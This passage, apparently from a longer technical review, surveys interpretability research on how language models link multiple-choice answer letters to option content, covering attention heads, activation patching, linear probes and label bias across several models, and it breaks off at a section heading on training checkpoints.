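Chinchilla has 80 layers, each with 64 attention heads and one MLP block, for a total of 5,200 components. On 128 questions from six MMLU subjects in which the model did particularly well, 32 heads and 13 MLP blocks supplied 80% of the total positive direct effect. To check these components' role, Lieberum and colleagues copied the outputs of all 45 from a run on one question into a run on another. This recovered most of the model's accuracy on the first question's letter.

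They then sorted the heads into four rough groups by where each one looks from the final position:

| Type of head | Where it looks |
|---|---|
| Correct-letter | The label of the correct option |
| Single-letter | Mostly the same label on every question |
| Uniform | All four labels about equally |
| Amplification | The last few tokens of the prompt |

The correct-letter heads are the best candidates for binding. One of them, L40 H62 (head 62 in layer 40), has the largest direct effect of any component. If yellow is option C, a head like this attends to "C" and raises that letter's logit.

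The label's position can't contain information about whether the label is correct, so that information must come from the head's query at the final position. To find its source, Lieberum and colleagues patched the connections between earlier components and the queries of the correct-letter heads, one at a time, and measured how the heads' attention changed. L24 H18, a head 16 layers before L40 H62, had the most notable and consistent effect.

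L24 H18 is a content gatherer. At the final position, it attends to the last tokens of the correct option's content and brings in information about that option. It adds little to any letter's logit directly, but patching it has a large effect on the answer because the correct-letter heads depend on it. Two other heads, L19 H51 and L26 H20, do the same. The content gatherers sometimes divide their attention between the ends of several options, which Lieberum and colleagues take as a sign that the model is uncertain.

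A correct-letter head must find the right label and also raise the logit of that letter. MLP blocks at the label positions make the second step possible. Mostly after layer 15, they strengthen the information about which letter is at each position, in a form that the heads can pass on to the output. They do this in the same way whichever option is correct.

In Chinchilla, the heads that directly raise the correct letter's logit read from the labels, so the model seems to retrieve the letter from there. Lieberum and colleagues had thought that a model might instead copy the letter forward to the content.

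The researchers studied only the end of this circuit in detail. It remains unclear how the model gathers the meaning of a whole option into its last token, or how the content gatherers find the right option. They speculate that the gatherers' query is a compressed version of the question, which matches the option that most resembles it. They also found a puzzling result when the correct answer was B: patching almost any of the 45 components individually had a negative effect on the correct letter. They suspect that other components compensate when one changes, which would distort such tests.

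Some parts of the circuit treat the letters unequally. Most of the 13 MLP blocks contribute strongly when the correct answer is one of one or two particular letters, but contribute little or even do harm when it is another letter. If these parts were out of balance, a model could have a label bias even though its correct-letter heads worked well.

### The Nth item in a list

The query of a correct-letter head must specify which label to attend to. It might specify the letter C, or the third item in the list, whatever its label. In an ordinary question, the third item is labeled C, so both specifications pick out the same label.

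To separate them, Lieberum and colleagues collected the queries and the label keys of each correct-letter head on 1,024 questions. They subtracted the averages and looked for the directions in which the vectors varied most. Three dimensions captured 65% to 80% of the variance. Replacing the full queries and keys with three-dimensional versions left the heads' attention just as effective. In this space, the keys of L40 H62 form four tight clusters at the corners of a tetrahedron, one for each label. The queries point towards the matching corner but are more scattered, perhaps because the model is more certain on some questions than on others.

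Three dimensions of the heads' queries and keys were enough to select between labels. This finding is useful even though the number three isn't surprising, since any four points fit into three dimensions.

Lieberum and colleagues then found that replacing the prompt's line breaks with other separators, or removing its introductory sentence, made no significant difference. With random capital letters such as O, E, B and P as labels, the three-dimensional version recovered between a third and a half of the loss. The heads therefore seem to use both an option's place in the list and the identity of its letter. New letters shouldn't have mattered if the three dimensions held only the place, and the three-dimensional version should have been of little use if they held only the identities of A, B, C and D.

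With unfamiliar letters, the queries and keys of L40 H62 still pointed in roughly the usual directions, but they were shorter. Shorter vectors can reduce the attention on the correct label without giving a wrong label the highest score. Suppose the correct label's attention score is normally 4 points above those of the other three labels. If the head attends only to labels, the correct one gets e⁴/(e⁴ + 3), or about 95% of its attention. If the query and the keys all shrink to half their length, every score falls to a quarter and the lead falls to 1. The correct label then gets only 48%, and the other three share the rest.

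The failure was more serious when the labels were 1, 2, 3 and 4. Chinchilla did badly even without patching, and the correct-letter heads didn't seem to contribute. In an informal check, Lieberum and colleagues found that the information identifying each number was intact at the label positions, but the heads barely attended to it.

Mueller and colleagues tested more directly whether the model tracks the answer's place in the list. Suppose one run of the corn question has yellow at C, and another has the labels Q, Z, R and X, with yellow at Z, the second label. An experimenter copies part of the second run's internal state into the first. If that part holds only the place in the list, the model should answer "B", the second label in the first run's list. If it holds the letter, the model should answer "Z", which isn't in that list.

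Mueller and colleagues used a trained search to find a part of the model's internal state that behaves in each of these ways. The search separated an option's place from its letter in many layers, which supports the view that a model can work out the place before the symbol there. But Lieberum and colleagues warn that this kind of method is more likely to find a match by overfitting, because the search is trained to fit a hypothesis.

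Using list position to link an option's letter to its content may be one case of a more general mechanism. Wong and colleagues describe a proposal by Feng and Steinhardt (2024) that a model links an entity to its attribute by giving both the same abstract ID, which it can refer to later. In a multiple-choice question, "third" could be an ID that "C" and "yellow" share.

### The layer that settles the answer in Olmo

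Chinchilla is a closed model, and Lieberum and colleagues did not settle whether other models work the same way. Wiegreffe and colleagues studied three open models, Olmo 0724 7B Instruct, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct, on Colors, HellaSwag and MMLU. They took pairs of prompts that differed only in where the right answer appeared, kept the pairs in which the model answered both prompts correctly, and patched the vector at the final position layer by layer.

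In Olmo, which has 32 layers, layer 24 was decisive. On the colour questions, patching an earlier layer left the answer unchanged, but patching layer 24 or a later one made the model give the other prompt's letter. Layer 24 was also decisive on HellaSwag, although layers 22 and 23 had small effects. When Wiegreffe and colleagues patched attention heads one at a time on some of the HellaSwag questions, a single head accounted for the effect at layer 24.

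At that point the choice doesn't yet appear as a letter. Under the logit lens, the chosen letter's score rises mainly at layers 26 and 29. Most of this increase comes from attention, with only one to four of the 32 heads in a layer contributing noticeably. The MLP blocks raise the scores of all the option letters together, so they do little to separate the right one from the rest.

This resembles the Chinchilla circuit, in which a few heads select an option and others make its letter more likely. But patching a head shows that the head changes the answer without showing where it gets its information. The head at layer 24 could therefore be a content gatherer, a correct-letter head or something in between.

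The important layers in Olmo were much the same for questions about colours, everyday situations and exam subjects, although the model's accuracy differed greatly across the three. Wiegreffe and colleagues found similar patterns in Llama and Qwen, but at different layers. Qwen favoured A at layer 20, whatever the right answer was, but treated the letters more equally from layer 22 onward. A model can therefore have a label bias in its middle layers that never reaches its output. However, these results come only from questions the model answered correctly, so they would exclude any on which the bias caused a wrong answer.

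### A late switch to unfamiliar labels

When the options were labeled Q, Z, R and X, Olmo's middle layers gave noticeable probability to A, B, C and D, which weren't in the prompt. At layer 29 the model switched abruptly to the correct label. Qwen made the same switch at layer 23. Wiegreffe and colleagues saw it again with the labels O, E, B and P.

One explanation is that the model first works out the option's position in the list and only later converts it into a symbol. Until then, the logit lens may show the third position as "C" because lists in the training data often label their third item that way.

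A test with digits fits this explanation. When the labels were 1 to 4, the logit lens showed almost no probability for A to D, so no switch was visible. But when Wiegreffe and colleagues patched between a prompt with letters and one with digits, keeping the right answer in the same position, the decisive layer was again 29. Changing the answer's position had pointed to layer 24. They suggest that layer 24 may encode the position and layer 29 the symbol at that position.

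If the late step failed, a model could pick the right option but output "C" when its label was "R". A score that compares only Q, Z, R and X would miss this error, even if "C" were far more probable than any of them.

Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that the late switch could explain why some models struggle with unusual labels. It could also help explain the large drops that Yang and colleagues found with Roman numerals. However, the switch is visible only in answers where it succeeded, and nobody has traced the wrong answers behind those drops to a failed switch.

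### Reading the letter beside the option's text

Studies of other models suggest that some information about the label does pass forward to the option's content. Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, found one or two especially influential heads, which they call decision heads, in each of four models: Llama 3 8B, Gemma 3 12B, OLMo 2 7B and Qwen3 4B. At the final position, these heads attend mainly to the line break after an option. The vector at that line break already encodes which of the four options it follows, and the head copies this information to the final position.

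The head copies very accurately. Sun and colleagues averaged the vectors at each option's tokens, calculated what the head would output if it attended there, and compared this with its actual output when the model chose each option. The cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, was above 0.99 for matching options and much lower for the others.

Sun and colleagues consider decision heads closer to content gatherers than to correct-letter heads, because decision heads read from the option's content. But they carry more than the option's meaning. For the corn question, a decision head would carry forward a code that distinguishes the third option from the rest. Since the labels always ran from A to D, the code could stand for the letter C, the third position, or both.

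The line break is a sensible place to store such information. The last token of an option's text can already draw on the whole option, but only the line break shows that the option has ended. *Listening to the Wise Few* (2024) compared several tokens as representatives of an option across a range of models, and its results also favoured the line break. The paper uses this token to look for heads that pick out the correct option by its content.

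In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) examined how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question about the year World War II ended, with the options 1776, 1945 and 1865, in that order. They had suspected that the model copies "B" forward to "1945" and marks that option as correct. A head at the final position could then find the mark and pick up the letter, which would lead later heads back to the label "B".

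Researchers found a small group of heads whose attention depended on internal features that represent a correct answer. When they weakened these features at the option "1945" and strengthened them at another option, the model's answer changed. This shows that the features help the model choose an option, at least on this question. It is weaker evidence for the rest of the process, because features that mark the correct option don't show where the model gets the letter.

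A model can both copy information forward and look back for it, as that suspected chain illustrates. The LessWrong post *“Correct Answer Features” Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities* reports that Llama 3 models have some heads that attend to the correct option's label and others that attend to the line break after it. A model with both kinds of head might still output the right letter if one kind failed.

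### Heads fixed on labels in Llama 2

Yang and colleagues give a less favourable account of heads that attend to labels. They ran Llama2-7B on pairs of questions that differed only in their labels, such as A to D in one and i to iv in the other, and patched each attention head in turn. A small number of heads, mostly between layers 15 and 25, had the largest effects. The top two, 18.31 and 24.29 (layer.head), attended almost only to the four labels. At the final position, 18.31 attended most to the label the model then output.

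Yang and colleagues conclude that the model relies too heavily on the labels, as if it were choosing the most suitable next token without properly connecting that token to an option's content. They see this as a sign of poor binding.

But the same attention pattern would appear in a model that binds perfectly. Chinchilla's correct-letter heads also attend only to labels, because information about content reaches them through their queries. An attention map shows which tokens a head attends to but doesn't explain why. The patching method has a similar limitation, because any head that passes a letter's identity to the output must behave differently when the letters change. The test would therefore pick out correct-letter heads whether or not they caused a bias.

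Yang and colleagues' better evidence comes from switching off 32 of the heads with the largest effects by setting their outputs to zero. If these heads were essential for binding, accuracy should collapse. They report a slight improvement instead. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

| | A–D | i–iv | 1–4 | x1–x4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | −2.01 | +7.03 | +1.17 | −3.09 |
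| RACE-Middle | −3.27 | +9.75 | −1.25 | −2.86 |
| RACE-High | +1.35 | +4.41 | +2.31 | +0.95 |

The average gain is 1.2 points, but this depends on the Roman numerals, where the model started close to chance. Without them, the average is a loss of 0.7 points. On MMLU with ordinary letters, accuracy fell from 36.5% to 34.5%. The model started only 11.5 points above chance, so it lost about a sixth of its advantage over guessing.

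Yang and colleagues found a clearer pattern in a second version of the experiment, where they replaced each head's output with its average over many questions. This removes whatever the head contributes to a particular answer. Accuracy rose on all three datasets with Roman numerals and fell in the other nine cases, by between 0.06 and 5.30 points. The heads seem to have helped accuracy a little with most labels and hurt it with Roman numerals.

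These results are consistent with the Chinchilla study, because the same heads could link content to familiar labels fairly well and favour the wrong label when the symbols are unusual. Other heads may take over when some are switched off, so a small drop in performance doesn't prove that those heads did little. Kamath and colleagues saw this kind of compensation in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where later heads began attending to a token after earlier ones had stopped.

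The largest Chinchilla model was good at answering with letters, and Lieberum and colleagues chose subjects in which it did especially well. Llama2-7B was much worse at this, so its heads may attend to labels without receiving much reliable information about the content. To test this, an experimenter could patch the query of head 18.31 with information about a different option and see whether the head's attention moved to that option's label.

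### Where the link could break

A model can give the wrong letter because a content gatherer or decision head attends to the wrong option. If the head attends to a wrong option such as grey and the model outputs grey's letter, binding has worked but the model has chosen the wrong content.

Sun and colleagues gave models factual questions along with a passage arguing for a particular wrong option. The passages led to wrong answers on 34% to 63% of the questions that the models otherwise got right, depending on the model. In the cases they traced, the decision heads' attention shifted from the correct option to the one the passage supported, and the heads copied that option's code as accurately as before. Restoring only the original attention of Llama 3's main decision head raised the probability of the correct letter by 42.1 percentage points. Restoring the head's whole output raised it by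 47.3 points, so the shift in attention accounted for most of the head's effect.

Sun and colleagues traced only cases in which the model switched to the option that the passage supported, so their result doesn't show that binding failures are rare. The models chose some other wrong option in roughly 1% to 9% of cases. If the passage had persuaded a model to pick one option but the model had given another option's letter, the answer would usually have been among these untraced cases.

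In a binding failure, by contrast, the content gatherer would pick out yellow at C, but the correct-letter head would attend to "A". Chinchilla's trouble with numerals comes closest to this, since the correct-letter heads hardly attended to the labels even though the numbers' identities were intact. But that observation came from an informal check, and the model may also have had difficulty choosing the content in the altered prompt.

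There is weaker evidence of the same problem in a model that answers questions about images. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) identifies four attention heads in Qwen2.5-VL that consistently single out one option's label. Their margin for that label over the others depends on which set of labels the prompt uses. A smaller margin would leave more room for error, but it wouldn't show that the model had selected the right content and then attended to the wrong label.

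The correct-letter head could also attend to the right label, "C", and still raise the wrong logit if the MLP blocks had not supplied a clear identity for that letter. None of these studies reports a wrong answer with this cause. It would be easy to distinguish from a failed search, because the head would not be attending to the right label in a failed search.

Even if all these steps worked, a strong preference for another letter could outweigh the result. Such a preference has been easier to find in wrong answers. Li and Gao (2024), as summarized by Wiegreffe and colleagues, traced GPT-2's preference for "A" to its MLP blocks. Changing a single vector in those blocks substantially reduced the bias. However, GPT-2 is weak on these tasks, so it may often have chosen "A" because it didn't know the answer, rather than because the bias overrode a correct choice.

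The most direct test would use questions on which a model picks the right text from a list but gives the wrong letter when asked for one. If its content gatherers still attended to the right option while its correct-letter heads attended to the wrong label, the failure would lie in the link between them. None of the studies described here reports that comparison.

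## Reading the chosen option from hidden states

The clearest evidence of a binding failure would be an internal state that encodes the right option while the model outputs another option's letter. Researchers look for such states with linear probes and sometimes with single attention heads. This only makes sense if the model chooses an option and finds its letter at different times, so that it can choose correctly and still get the letter wrong.

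### The option's place and its letter

Wong and colleagues looked for these two moments in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (28 layers) and Qwen3-8B (36 layers). They used 2,365 four-option science questions from ARC-Easy and 100 questions about the colour of an unnamed object. Every prompt ended with "Answer: (", so the next token should be a letter.

Wong and colleagues trained two kinds of probe on 90% of the ARC-Easy questions. A yes-or-no probe reads the vector at the line break after each option and predicts whether that option wins. A four-way probe reads a single vector after the whole list and predicts which of the four options wins. They tried the four-way probe at the line break after the last option and at each token of "Answer: (".

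At the last line break, before the model had processed the word "Answer", the four-way probe was already accurate in the middle layers. In the answer prefix, its accuracy stayed low until the later layers and then rose sharply.

In an ordinary list, a probe that outputs "C" could be reading either the letter or the place. To separate them, Wong and colleagues shuffled the labels, left the texts in place and applied the same probe without retraining it. The corn question might then look like this:

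```
Corn is yellow. What color is corn?
(B) grey
(D) blue
(A) yellow
(C) pink
Answer: (
```

Yellow is still third, but its label is now A. If a vector encodes the position of the chosen option, the probe should output "C", which it learned as the label for the third option. If the vector encodes the letter, the probe should output "A".

At the last line break, the probe's output matched the chosen option's position in the list in the middle layers, but didn't match its letter in any layer. In the later layers of the answer prefix, the output matched the letter almost perfectly and no longer matched the position. Both models seem to select an option by position, such as "the third option", soon after reading the list and convert it to a letter, such as "A", just before answering. A binding failure could occur during that conversion.

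The two models may store an option's place in the list somewhat differently. Wong and colleagues plotted the vectors at the labels along the directions of greatest variation and found that the vectors grouped by place in the list. Shuffling the labels rearranged these groups substantially in Qwen3-8B but much less in the Llama model, so Qwen3-8B seems to mix an option's place in the list with its letter's place in the alphabet.

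Within each group, the vectors also differed depending on whether the option before that label was correct. A model could use this information to find the answer by elimination, as Lieberum and colleagues suspected one attention head in Chinchilla of doing.

Wong and colleagues sometimes describe the probe's target as the correct option and sometimes as the option the model chooses. This ambiguity matters for binding failures because the two differ when the model answers incorrectly, and the study doesn't analyse wrong answers separately.

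### Changing the signal to see if the letter changes

Wong and colleagues also used patching to test whether the models use these signals. They paired each prompt with an altered one in which the right option had swapped either its label or its content with another option. They then changed only the part of each vector that the yes-or-no probe reads:

```
new vector = altered vector + (clean score − altered score) × w
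```

Here w is the probe's direction, a vector of length 1, and the score is how far a vector extends in that direction. The rest of the vector stays as it was. To measure the effect, they compared the logit of the original answer letter in three runs:

```
faithfulness = (patched − altered) / (clean − altered)
```

A value of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the letter's logit.

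Suppose the clean prompt has yellow at C, while the altered prompt has yellow at A and grey at C. Label-aligned patching copies the score of option C in the clean run, where it is yellow, onto option C in the altered run, where it is grey. Content-aligned patching copies yellow's score onto yellow. The table gives the faithfulness of both kinds, and of a version that copies the whole vector instead of the score:

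| | Llama, labels swapped | Llama, content swapped | Qwen, labels swapped | Qwen, content swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-aligned, score | 0.870 | 0.747 | 0.450 | 0.380 |
| Content-aligned, score | −0.01 | −0.281 | 0.047 | −0.003 |
| Label-aligned, whole vector | 0.937 | 0.178 | 0.717 | 0.910 |
| Content-aligned, whole vector | 1.02 | 0.702 | 0.760 | 0.713 |

Wong and colleagues take the difference between the top two rows to mean that the score is tied more to the label than to the content. But yellow is the right answer in both runs, so content-aligned patching replaces one high score with another and should have very little effect, wherever the model attaches the score.

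The label-aligned results are more informative. That patch gives grey a high score and yellow a low one, and the model's output shifts toward grey's letter. A single number at the end of each option therefore influences which letter the model gives. This number accounts for most of the change in the letter's logit in Llama and a little under half in Qwen.

The whole-vector results suggest that information about the letter also reaches the line break. When only the labels were swapped, yellow had the same text and position in both runs, yet copying the vector at its line break restored the original letter completely in Llama and by about three-quarters in Qwen. The copied vector probably carried the old label, much like the code that Sun and colleagues' decision heads read from the same place. Llama's score of 0.178 fits this pattern less well. Wong and colleagues think the copied vector clashed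 with the surrounding text.

By contrast, patching the four-way probe's directions at the last line break or at the word "Answer" had almost no effect on the output letter. The effect grew at the colon and became strong only at the opening bracket. So the probe can read the chosen option right after the list, but that early signal doesn't control the output by itself.

The model may compute the letter from the four separate option scores, in which case the record of the winning option at the end of the list is a by-product. Or it may use that record through directions that the probe doesn't read. Not knowing which is true makes failures harder to diagnose. Suppose a probe reads "third option" at the last line break and the model then gives the wrong letter. If the record is a by-product, the model may have chosen a different option elsewhere and correctly given that option's letter.

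### Finding a label by its place

A model that turns an option's position into a letter may be using the shared IDs that Feng and Steinhardt propose in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023). If a prompt says that Ann has a cat and Ben has a dog, "Ben" and "dog" would share an ID. The model would identify Ben's animal by retrieving the one with his ID.

To test what links an attribute to its partner, Feng and Steinhardt swapped the stored vectors of two attributes, such as "cat" and "dog". The model still linked each attribute to its original partner, so the link depended on something inside the vectors and not on their position in the text.

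Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) connected these IDs to the order in which items appear. According to Wong and colleagues' summary, a small set of directions in the model's internal state encodes this order, and this encoding affects which items the model links.

The patching experiment by Mueller and colleagues, which separated an option's place from its letter, shows how well this idea fits lettered questions. In the best layer, copying the place made the model give the label at that place in its own prompt in 84% of tests for Llama-3.1-8B on ARC-Easy and 88% for Gemma-2-2B. Copying the whole vector did so in 72% and 74% of tests, so the trained search isolated something more specific than the whole vector. On the colour questions, the best-layer figures for three models were between 91% and 100%.

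Those tests included only questions that the models answered correctly, so they show that a lookup by place can work but not how often it fails.

*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on ten binding tasks and found that lookup by position worked well for items near the start or end of the context but became unreliable in the middle. The models compensated with two other mechanisms that give a sharper signal. This weakness may matter little in a list of four options, which has only two in the middle. In a list of ten, an imprecise position signal could lead a model to pick the right content but give the label of a neighboring option.

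### When the question comes after the options

The score that Wong and colleagues patched is a correct-answer feature, a direction in a model's internal state that represents, at the end of each option's text, how good that option is. Such features can't fully explain how models answer multiple-choice questions, because a model sometimes has no way to evaluate an option by the end of that option's text.

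If a question lists two rock-paper-scissors hands and asks which would win, the model can't score the first hand before reading the second. Rock, for example, beats scissors but loses to paper. A prompt may also put an important detail, or even the whole question, after the options.

The word-matching experiment on Llama 3 models tested that last case by comparing the usual order with prompts that listed the options first. It used three model-task pairs with at least 90% accuracy in both orders. One was Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on ARC-Easy, which scored 98.6% with the question first and 91.8% with the question last. For each order, the experimenter listed the attention heads that together accounted for 80% of the direct effect on the correct letter. The two lists were nearly identical, and the heads with the largest effects ranked the same in both.

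The model can't mark options as correct before it reads the question, so heads that work whether the question comes before or after the options probably don't depend entirely on correct-answer features.

But a list of direct effects leaves out much of the computation. It would mostly omit Chinchilla's content gatherers, for example, because they add little to any letter's logit. A model could choose the option in two different ways, depending on the order of the options, and then use the same heads to give its letter, which would fit the two-step account well.

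The same attention head could attend to the right option's line break whether the question comes before or after the options. When the question comes first, the key at each option's line break can already include the model's judgment of whether that option is correct. When the question comes last, the key can describe the option's content, and the query at the final position can contain what the question asks for.

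The results may also depend on the choice of models, which all came from the Llama 3 family. The 90% requirement excluded any that scored too low with the unusual order. Llama-3.1-8B, whose ARC-Easy score fell by 36 points when the question came last, may rely much more on evaluating each option as it processes the text.

The objection therefore rules out correct-answer features as the only mechanism, but they could still be one of several. When the question comes first, changing these features changes the answer, both in Wong and colleagues' patching and in Kamath and colleagues' work on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

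### Attention heads that beat the model's own letters

*Listening to the Wise Few* looks in single attention heads for right choices that the model's letter doesn't show. For each head, it compares the query at the final position with the key at the line break after each option:

```
score of option i = query at the final position · key after option i
```

The option with the highest score counts as the head's answer. The calculation leaves out the model's usual adjustment for the distance between tokens, so it measures the match in content more than the head's actual attention.

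The paper calls the heads that do well on this measure select-and-copy heads. For each benchmark, it picked the most accurate head on 5% of 10,000 questions and tested it on the rest. The prompts had no instructions and no worked examples. These are the accuracies in percent for two base models:

| Benchmark | Llama-3-8B, letter | Llama-3-8B, head | Llama-3.1-70B, letter | Llama-3.1-70B, head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
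| MMLU | 60.3 | 61.0 | 72.9 | 75.9 |
| Cosmos QA | 54.9 | 70.6 | 88.9 | 91.3 |
| HellaSwag | 33.5 | 60.9 | 69.5 | 85.2 |
| HaluDialogue | 46.6 | 52.3 | 18.9 | 68.7 |

These figures give a minimum for how often the head finds the right option when the model's letter is wrong. On HellaSwag, the head in Llama-3-8B was 27.4 percentage points more accurate than the letter, so the head must have been right and the letter wrong on at least 27.4% of all questions. The letter was wrong on 66.5% of questions, so the head found the right option in at least 41% of those cases. On MMLU, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 2%.

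Switching off all the select-and-copy heads in Llama-3.1-8B reduced its accuracy to nearly chance. The model's answers therefore depend on these heads, which makes it less likely that the search found heads that only happened to agree with the answer key.

But the recovered answers don't necessarily come from binding failures. On HellaSwag without examples, Lee and colleagues' models often seemed not to infer that they should answer with a letter, and the same problem could account for many of the wrong letters here. In *Listening to the Wise Few*, too, adding worked examples recovered part of the missing accuracy.

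Every question in the paper also had two extra options, "None of the above" and "I don't know", which were never correct. Llama-3.1-70B scored 18.9% on HaluDialogue, below the 25% expected from guessing among the four real options, so it may often have chosen one of the extra two. A search for the most accurate head would favour heads that rarely select them. Part of the 50-point gain may therefore come from avoiding two options that were added for this test.

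As a useful check, the paper also picked heads without the benchmark's answers, using a word-matching task. Those heads did very well on MMLU and Cosmos QA but fell behind on HellaSwag and HaluDialogue, so the advantage on the last two depends more on using the correct answers to choose the head.

### What a probe learns from the answer key

A trained probe raises the same concern more strongly, because it has thousands of adjustable weights. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2025) trained two probes on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, one to predict the right option and the other to predict the option the model would choose. They build on work by Orgad and colleagues (2025) and Gekhman and colleagues (2025), who had also found that a simple classifier can often read the right answer from a model's internal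 states when the model's output is wrong.

The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in percent. Agreement is the share of questions on which the model and the right-answer probe picked the same option. The last column is calculated from the other three.

| Benchmark | Model | Probe | Agreement | Wrong letters with the right option readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ-Age | 59.9 | 89.1 | 59.2 | 73 to 87 |
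| TruthfulQA | 56.7 | 76.3 | 62.1 | 45 to 66 |
| GSM8k | 32.6 | 36.6 | 53.7 | 6 to 37 |
| MMLU STEM | 54.7 | 54.9 | 91.1 | 0 to 10 |
| ARC-Challenge | 85.0 | 85.2 | 98.0 | 1 to 7 |

To get the range, let r be the share of questions on which only the probe is right and m the share on which only the model is right. The probe's gain in accuracy is r − m, so r is at least as large as the gain. The two also can't disagree on fewer than r + m of the questions. This gives:

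```
gain ≤ r ≤ (disagreement + gain) / 2
```

The recovery rate is r divided by the share of questions the model got wrong. On ARC-Challenge, the gain is 0.2 points and the disagreement is 2.0 points, so r is at most 1.1% of all questions. The model got 15% wrong, so the recovery rate is at most about 7%.

All five benchmarks require the model to link an option to a label. If this link often broke while the right option remained readable at the end of the prompt, the probe should have done clearly better than the model on all of them. But on MMLU STEM and ARC-Challenge, it corrected no more than about one in ten of the model's wrong letters.

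This doesn't quite prove that binding failures were rare on those two benchmarks. In Wong and colleagues' models, the winning option's position was easiest to read at the line break after the last option and harder to read near the output. A probe trained on the last token would have missed a correct choice that never reached that token. Park and colleagues also chose the prompt that spread each model's answers most evenly over the options, which removes some of the label bias that can cause binding failures.

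The high recovery rates are harder to attribute to binding failures. The right choice is "undetermined" on about half of the BBQ questions. The Llama model chose that option in only 13% to 27% of cases, depending on the topic, while the probe chose it in 38% to 51%. A probe trained on the right answers can learn that "undetermined" is often correct in this benchmark, so it may choose that option even when the model had not selected it internally.

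TruthfulQA has a similar problem. It asks about popular misconceptions, so training could teach a probe to prefer the more careful-sounding option. Without options, Qwen2.5-7B answered only 41.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 58.8% when it chose from a list. Many of its wrong letters therefore probably match false statements that it would also have written out in full, which makes them errors of content rather than binding.

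A probe that reads a general signal for "the option this model has picked" should work on any lettered question. Wong and colleagues' yes-or-no probe transferred from science questions to questions about colours. Park and colleagues found that most of their probes transferred poorly, except between benchmarks that need similar skills. When they used what the probes had learned from TruthfulQA to adjust the model on BBQ-Age, the model's agreement with the right-answer probe rose by 5.7 points. This pattern suggests that the right-answer probes read information specific to a type of task.

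A probe for the right answer can show that a model's internal state contains enough information to work out the answer. For a binding failure, the model must also have picked that answer, even though it gave the wrong letter.

### Random pairs

Another way to stop a probe from learning the task is to make up new answers for every question, so that it can't learn them during training. Each prompt in *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) listed eight random pairs of a noun and an action, followed by 64 random tokens and a question asking for the action paired with one of the nouns. The task had no option letters, but it resembles the last step of a lettered question, in which the model has picked an answer and needs the symbol that goes with it.

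Ravulapalli and colleagues tested 16 models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters, of which 14 made enough mistakes to analyse. On the questions these models got wrong, the probe gave the right action 32% of the time on average, against 12.5% for a random choice among the eight listed actions. The best result was 65%, for OPT-1.3B, and the results for two models were below 12.5%.

A probe could beat that baseline by tending to pick the most recent action, for example. To rule this out, Ravulapalli and colleagues kept the list the same and changed only the noun they asked about. A probe that ignored the question would have been right 12.5% of the time. The probes averaged 37 percentage points above that.

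They also pushed the model's internal state toward the action that the probe had read. This raised accuracy in all eight models tested, by an average of 16.8 points, and corrected more errors than pushing in a random direction. The answer that the probe read was therefore in a form that the rest of the model could use.

This is good evidence that a model can store the right pairing and still output the wrong partner. But the probe failed on about two-thirds of the errors, so the right pairing was often missing or stored in a form that the probe couldn't read. In a follow-up, *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), a probe was correct on 73% of the questions that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B answered incorrectly.

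These rates shouldn't be applied directly to lettered questions, which have fewer pairs, a familiar format and no random text in between. The larger Qwen2.5-14B was right on 97.9% of the random pairs, which left too few errors to measure.

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger contrast on a similar task. For example, a prompt set KEY1 to "apple" and KEY2 to "banana", with a long stretch of filler after each, and then asked for KEY1. When Qwen2.5-3B gave a wrong value, a probe recovered the right one 74% of the time. Karim and colleagues put chance at 2%.

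That chance level assumes a guess among about 50 possible values, but only two of them appear in each prompt. A probe that detected only which two values were present would be right half the time. If the question always asks for the first key, as in this example, a probe could also succeed by selecting the first value without linking it to a key. The result is consistent with a binding failure, but it lacks the control that Ravulapalli and colleagues got by changing the question.

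### The final letter during reasoning

A probe trained on the answer key is trained to predict the right option even when the model is about to choose another. Training the probe on the model's own choices avoids this problem. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) trained such choice probes on models that reason at length before giving a letter.

One of these models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, answered questions from a corrected version of MMLU. A quarter of the way through its reasoning, the probe identified the final letter 29.4% of the time, compared with 26.7% for always guessing the most common letter. By the end, the probe's accuracy was 91.5%. The low early accuracy could mean that the model hadn't chosen yet, but the probe covered only 64 tokens at a time and may have missed an earlier choice. Han and colleagues also withheld a verdict on the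 experiment because one of its controls failed.

That control was part of a test of whether a probe reads the final choice or just the next letter the model will write. Just before the model named an option that it would later reject, a separate probe for the upcoming letter was right 79.4% of the time, while the probe for the final letter was right only 30.3%. A probe could also be reading just the next letter at the opening bracket in Wong and colleagues' prompts, where the chosen letter is the next token. This is much less likely at the line break after the last option, because the next word is "Answer" whatever the model has chosen.

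Han and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B with a probe that could read all of the reasoning so far. Even before the model had mentioned any letter, this probe identified its final letter 40 percentage points more often than always guessing the same letter would have. The final letter was readable much earlier here than in other parts of the study, but the reason is unclear because the models, questions and probes all differed.

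The Qwen3-8B experiment also included 102 questions that the model got wrong. On these, the probe gave the model's own wrong letter 79.8% of the time and the right letter 11.5% of the time. On most of these questions, the model apparently favoured the wrong option well before it answered. If it had often reasoned its way to the right option and then lost the link to its letter, the probe should have given the right letter much more often, because it had learned mostly from answers in which the reasoning and the letter agreed. The 11.5% isn't a rate of binding failures, since it includes the probe's own mistakes and moments when the model still favoured the right option before changing its mind.

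## Model size, training checkpoints and instruction tuning

To find out when binding appears and what causes it, researchers test checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, or compare versions of one model that were trained differently. Probes and patching can't show this because they describe models that have finished training.

### Olmo between 80,000 and 100,000 steps

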